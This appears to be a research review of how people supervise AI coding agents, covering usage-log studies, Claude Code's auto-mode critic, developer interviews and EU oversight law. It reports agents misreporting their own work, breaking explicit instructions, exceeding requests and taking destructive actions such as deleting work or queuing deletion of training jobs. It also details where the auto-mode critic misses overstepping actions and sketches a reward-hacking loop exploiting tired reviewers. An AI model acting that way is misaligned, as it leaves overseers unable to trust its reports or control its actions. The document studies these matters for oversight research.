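An independent study, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of them. The Stanford researchers were surprised that their figure for the agent was so much lower than Anthropic's. The two groups of users differ, and the definitions may too. Anthropic also counts stops to gather test results, which a stricter count of clarifying questions would leave out.

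Interruptions are also a small part of supervision. According to Baumann and colleagues, users objected after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure in their next message. Most feedback therefore arrived after the agent had stopped, and anyone who counted only approvals and interruptions would miss it. (A language model assigned these labels, and developers who share their logs may not be typical.)

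The rate of objections was about the same when the agent wrote nearly all the code. These sessions grew from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when person and agent shared the writing. The agent's code may have been better, or users may have checked it less. An automated scan gives some support to the second explanation. It found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, 0.15 when the two shared the work and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The projects and the kinds of code may also have differed, so the scan doesn't show that lighter checking caused the higher rate of security problems.

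Almost all of this supervision covers short stretches of work. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat, and the median in Anthropic's data was 45 seconds. Only one in a thousand SWE-chat turns lasted longer than 55 minutes. These records are weak evidence about how people supervise an agent that works alone for hours.

In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build with its models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Involvement may be lower on complex tasks because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

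### What users correct

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. A language model searched the logs and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. Experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

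Some sessions took place in a code editor, where people tend to work closely with the agent, and others on the command line, where they tend to delegate more. The table lists the six most common problems, and an episode can involve more than one.

| Problem | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| It misunderstood the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
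| It misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Its code was faulty | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| It misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| It did more than the user had asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |

False reports are a particular problem for supervision because a person who delegates a task often relies on the agent's account of it. In a typical case, the agent said that a feature worked and the developer replied that it still failed. The rate of problems fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but violated instructions and false reports made up a growing share of the rest. Agents and tasks also changed over this period, so the trend has several possible causes.

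In 90.5% of episodes, the developer only wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. These proportions are approximate, since the language model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

Only 9.3% of the episodes in the study had a visible resolution in the log. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. The 3.0% figure doesn't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the study counted a problem only if a developer objected to it, which left out mistakes that the agent had found and fixed first.

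Tang and colleagues argue that the damage stayed small because developers kept stepping in, and that agents working in the background won't have this protection. The logs can't show what would have happened if developers hadn't objected, but the command-line sessions give the concern some support. When an agent did damage in a command-line session, it affected systems outside the project in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% in editors.

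The study also offers some evidence about long-run coherence. It attributes 4.3% of episodes to lost context, such as when an agent returned to an interface style the developer had already replaced. The true share could be higher, because the cause was unclear in 26.9% of episodes. Problems also tended to recur within a project. After a session with at least one problem, the next session also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Some projects may be harder than others, but developers still can't assume that a correction will carry over to later sessions.

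### How auto mode checks actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a critic. Anthropic made it the default for several subscription plans in August 2026 and began extending it to most of its other Claude apps in October. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode sorts actions.

Suppose the tennis club's agent is working on the booking site. It can read and search files without a check, because those actions don't change anything. Commands the user has specifically allowed also go ahead, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any program. Edits to files inside the project need no check, since the user can review and undo them later. The critic examines everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

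The critic first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. It examines the action again, and reasons before deciding, only if it objected the first time. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. But the second pass also released some dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, 6.6% got through after the first pass and 17% after both.

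In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the critic recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, if a club secretary asks the agent to tidy up the club's database, the critic might treat that as permission to delete last year's bookings. Anthropic tried changing the critic's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

#### What the critic sees

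The critic reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it that a table of bookings is disposable. But the critic also can't tell whether the agent found the table's name in the database or guessed it. Anthropic tested a version that included the explanations and tool results, and that version did worse on the cases where agents had overstepped.

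Human reviewers benefited from more information in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, so a critic and a person may need different evidence. Anthropic has since given the critic a few specific facts, such as whether there are unsaved changes when a command could discard them, and whether the destination is public when the agent is about to send code elsewhere.

#### When a person gets the decision back

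The run continues after a block. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around it. It can also ask the user for permission. This makes a false alarm less harmful than the unexplained warnings in the experiment by Vasudev and colleagues.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode goes back to asking a person for approval, or ends the run if nobody is connected to the session. If the critic wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 1,000 checked actions would have an average of four false alarms, which an agent could usually get past. With 5,000 checked actions, the average would be 20, enough to end an unattended run in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

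Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The critic flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often auto mode prevents serious damage. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

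### Comparing harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how harmful the agent's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

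The comparison was not randomised. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced, worked on different projects or kept better safeguards around their live systems. Any of these could have lowered the rate of serious harm regardless of the critic. The comparison could also understate the critic's effect if people turned on auto mode for longer and riskier tasks.

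The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose Anthropic's systems had flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual approval sessions and about 260 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. About six of the flagged manual approval sessions would have contained serious harm, as would about six (2.4%) of the flagged auto mode sessions, so the two modes would be equally safe per session. Anthropic's account doesn't include each mode's flagging rate, which would show how much this matters.

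The same caution applies to productivity. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers submit about 25% more sets of code changes, but developers who were already productive may be more likely to turn it on. A fairer test would randomly assign auto mode to some of the people willing to use it, then compare serious harm across all sessions in both groups.

### Checks in other commercial agents

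Other companies are moving away from asking a person about every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in a response to a US government consultation, argued for sending reviewers only uncertain or high-impact actions. In their responses, Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, named approval fatigue as a central weakness.

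Amazon's service for building agents, Bedrock Agents, gives developers two kinds of human check. A person can approve or refuse a proposed action, or the agent can hand over control so that the person can change the action's details or add information before it goes ahead. The second kind is useful when a refusal alone wouldn't give the agent enough information to correct the action. For example, if a tennis club's agent is about to email every member, the secretary could correct the list of recipients instead of rejecting the message.

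Google has added a critic that reviews plans when no person does, and reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%. Planning seems a good stage for a critic, given how often Claude Code users reject the plans they see. However, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often tasks failed before and what else changed at the same time. Such a critic can detect a missing step, but not that the user would have preferred a different plan.

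### What developers do when they oversee agents

Usage logs leave out much of what people do before and after a run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers how they worked with coding agents and identified four forms of oversight. All three researchers and 12 of the developers work at Microsoft.

| Form of oversight | What developers did |
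|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions and chose how much the agent could do alone |
| Planning together | Revised the plan with the agent, divided the task into small parts and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves |
| Monitoring in real time | Glanced at the agent's log or reasoning, and stopped it if something seemed wrong |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests and asked for corrections |

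The first two forms take place before the agent starts the main work. One developer learned to plan in detail and settle technical decisions in writing first, because the agent would make an important decision and, hours later, forget it and make a different one. This failure of long-run coherence produced "a hodgepodge of a project". Others gave the agent small tasks that they could test separately, which left it fewer decisions to keep consistent.

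Developers seldom monitored agents in real time. When they did, they relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. That matches Anthropic's finding that 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption may therefore not mean that someone was monitoring carefully, because a person can notice that an agent is taking too long without following its work. Two developers found mid-run corrections unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

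The people supervising coding agents discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of supervision. Some read every line when the code would become part of a larger system, but checked prototypes only lightly. They found agents' code harder to understand than their own, even when they wanted to make a small change. Each correction also gave them more to check, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code while fixing the problem.

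#### Shortcuts in review

To save time, developers relied on four assumptions, and experiments elsewhere give reasons to question each of them.

Developers assumed that an agent follows its plan, and that a good plan therefore means good work. But in the experiment by Felder and colleagues, agents often left out things that ordinary plans had called for. Developers also assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests. When Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects that the tests missed, people fixed fewer than half of them.

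The third shortcut was to skim the agent's output and explanations for anything odd. Skimming can reveal an unnecessary function, but a reminder email that is an hour wrong looks normal. Finally, developers tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well, such as a new programming language. One developer was more confident when two agents gave similar answers. Agreement is some evidence of correctness, but it is weaker than it seems because different models often make the same mistakes.

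Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as practical adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody could check everything an agent does. How safe a shortcut is depends on the task. Relying on tests makes sense if the developer wrote them carefully, but it makes much less sense if the agent wrote both the code and the tests.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when most of the developers gave agents fairly small tasks. This may be why they could do without real-time monitoring. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight can't glance at its work every few minutes and has much more to review in the morning.

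### Human attention as the bottleneck

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

If agents do six hours of work for every hour an employee works, an employee with a 40-hour week would have 240 hours of agent work to supervise. Spending ten hours a week on review would leave two and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. That may be enough to look at a result and a few tests, but not to follow how the agent reached the result.

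Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve. In response, employees have taken on what they call "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring groups of agents. This resembles tuning the evaluator in Anthropic's long software builds. An improvement to such a tool or critic can help many runs, while reviewing one result helps only that run. However, a mistake in the tool also affects many runs.

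In *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for people. Some waiting may save far more time than it loses, as when an agent pauses for an hour before deleting a database. Some of the delay may also come from agents that have finished and need a new task. Still, the figure explains why a company would want fewer routine prompts.

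Anthropic is an unusual employer because its staff know the models well, and it benefits if customers believe that agents can do this much work. But the basic problem, that agents produce more than people can review, doesn't depend on Anthropic's figures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any visible failure, because reviewers keep approving work after they have stopped examining it. A company that counts only completed reviews would not detect the change.

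### Automate routine approvals or support the reviewer

Few people defend asking for approval of every command. The dispute is over what should replace it.

Anthropic's approach is to let a critic handle routine actions while people remain able to step in. In its February study, Anthropic argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Fairly direct evidence supports this approach. People approve nearly everything, many turn off the approval prompts, and in Anthropic's experiment the critic blocked far more of the planted commands than the testers did.

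*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervision can fail even with fewer prompts. (Passi also worked on the Microsoft interviews.) A reviewer needs to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and judge it critically. Using agents gives people less practice at all three, so they are least prepared for the rare cases when they have to take over. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial automation, which she called an irony of automation.

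They also warn that poor supervision could make agents worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired reviewers will reward plans that are confident and easy to skim. The agent then learns to produce more such plans, which reviewers examine even less. This is a form of reward hacking that exploits a human reviewer instead of a critic model. They consider this feedback loop possible but have not observed it.

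#### Proposed changes

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the agents and the workplaces that use them. A reviewer could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would make it harder to go along with a poor one. The agent could finish a meaningful unit of work, such as the whole cancellation page, and present all its changes together for review. For important decisions, the harness could prompt the reviewer to state what assumption the approval depends on.

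Employers could plant known errors in agents' work to find out whether reviewers catch them, and treat a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or more training. They could also rotate reviewers between tasks, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and assign reviews to people who don't benefit from approving the work. In interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI (Anthropic, *Working with AI*, 2026). Companies that reorganise in this way could use the opportunity to decide who reviews the agents' work and how much time they get for it.

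These measures have drawbacks. Planting errors and timing reviews are forms of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. The extra work would also take up attention that is already scarce. In the Waypoint experiment, a more demanding review of a plan took ten minutes longer.

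#### Where the two sides disagree

The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for matters that need no judgement, and they accept that an agent can act without approval within limits. Anthropic wants people to review the most serious actions. They disagree about whether people who are rarely asked to review an action can still make good decisions.

Suppose the tennis club's agent works all afternoon in auto mode, and then the critic blocks three actions in a row. The secretary has to judge an unfamiliar request after not following the work for hours. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the secretary will often get this wrong. Anthropic's experiment doesn't test this, because it compared people and the critic on single commands. But it suggests that routine prompts wouldn't have kept the secretary alert, since testers who had already seen many of them did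 worse.

The evidence that agents erode skill is also incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues draw mainly on older forms of automation, studies of AI-assisted writing and accounts by developers who find it hard to stay engaged. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed far more hidden defects than beginners, which supports the claim that reviewers need skill but doesn't show that using agents erodes it.

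Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and the user has to keep up with its plan as it unfolds. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that no display can cure fatigue or supply missing expertise, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this argument, since a new display raised people's confidence but didn't help them catch more errors.

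A third objection is that better-aligned agents will need less supervision. The reply is that developers train alignment partly on people's ratings, so more of the same training won't correct the problem if tired or uncritical users prefer fluent and agreeable output.

A company could test much of this by randomly assigning teams to auto mode alone or to auto mode with batched reviews, planted errors and regular practice without agents, then comparing how many serious mistakes each group catches after six months. The planted errors may help, since people in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did better after seeing what they had missed.

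### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many of the systems used in hiring, education and credit decisions are high-risk, but an agent that builds a tennis club's website normally would not be. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The Act imposes no general duty to approve each action, so a critic could handle routine checks as long as people kept these abilities. Under an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026),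 the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.
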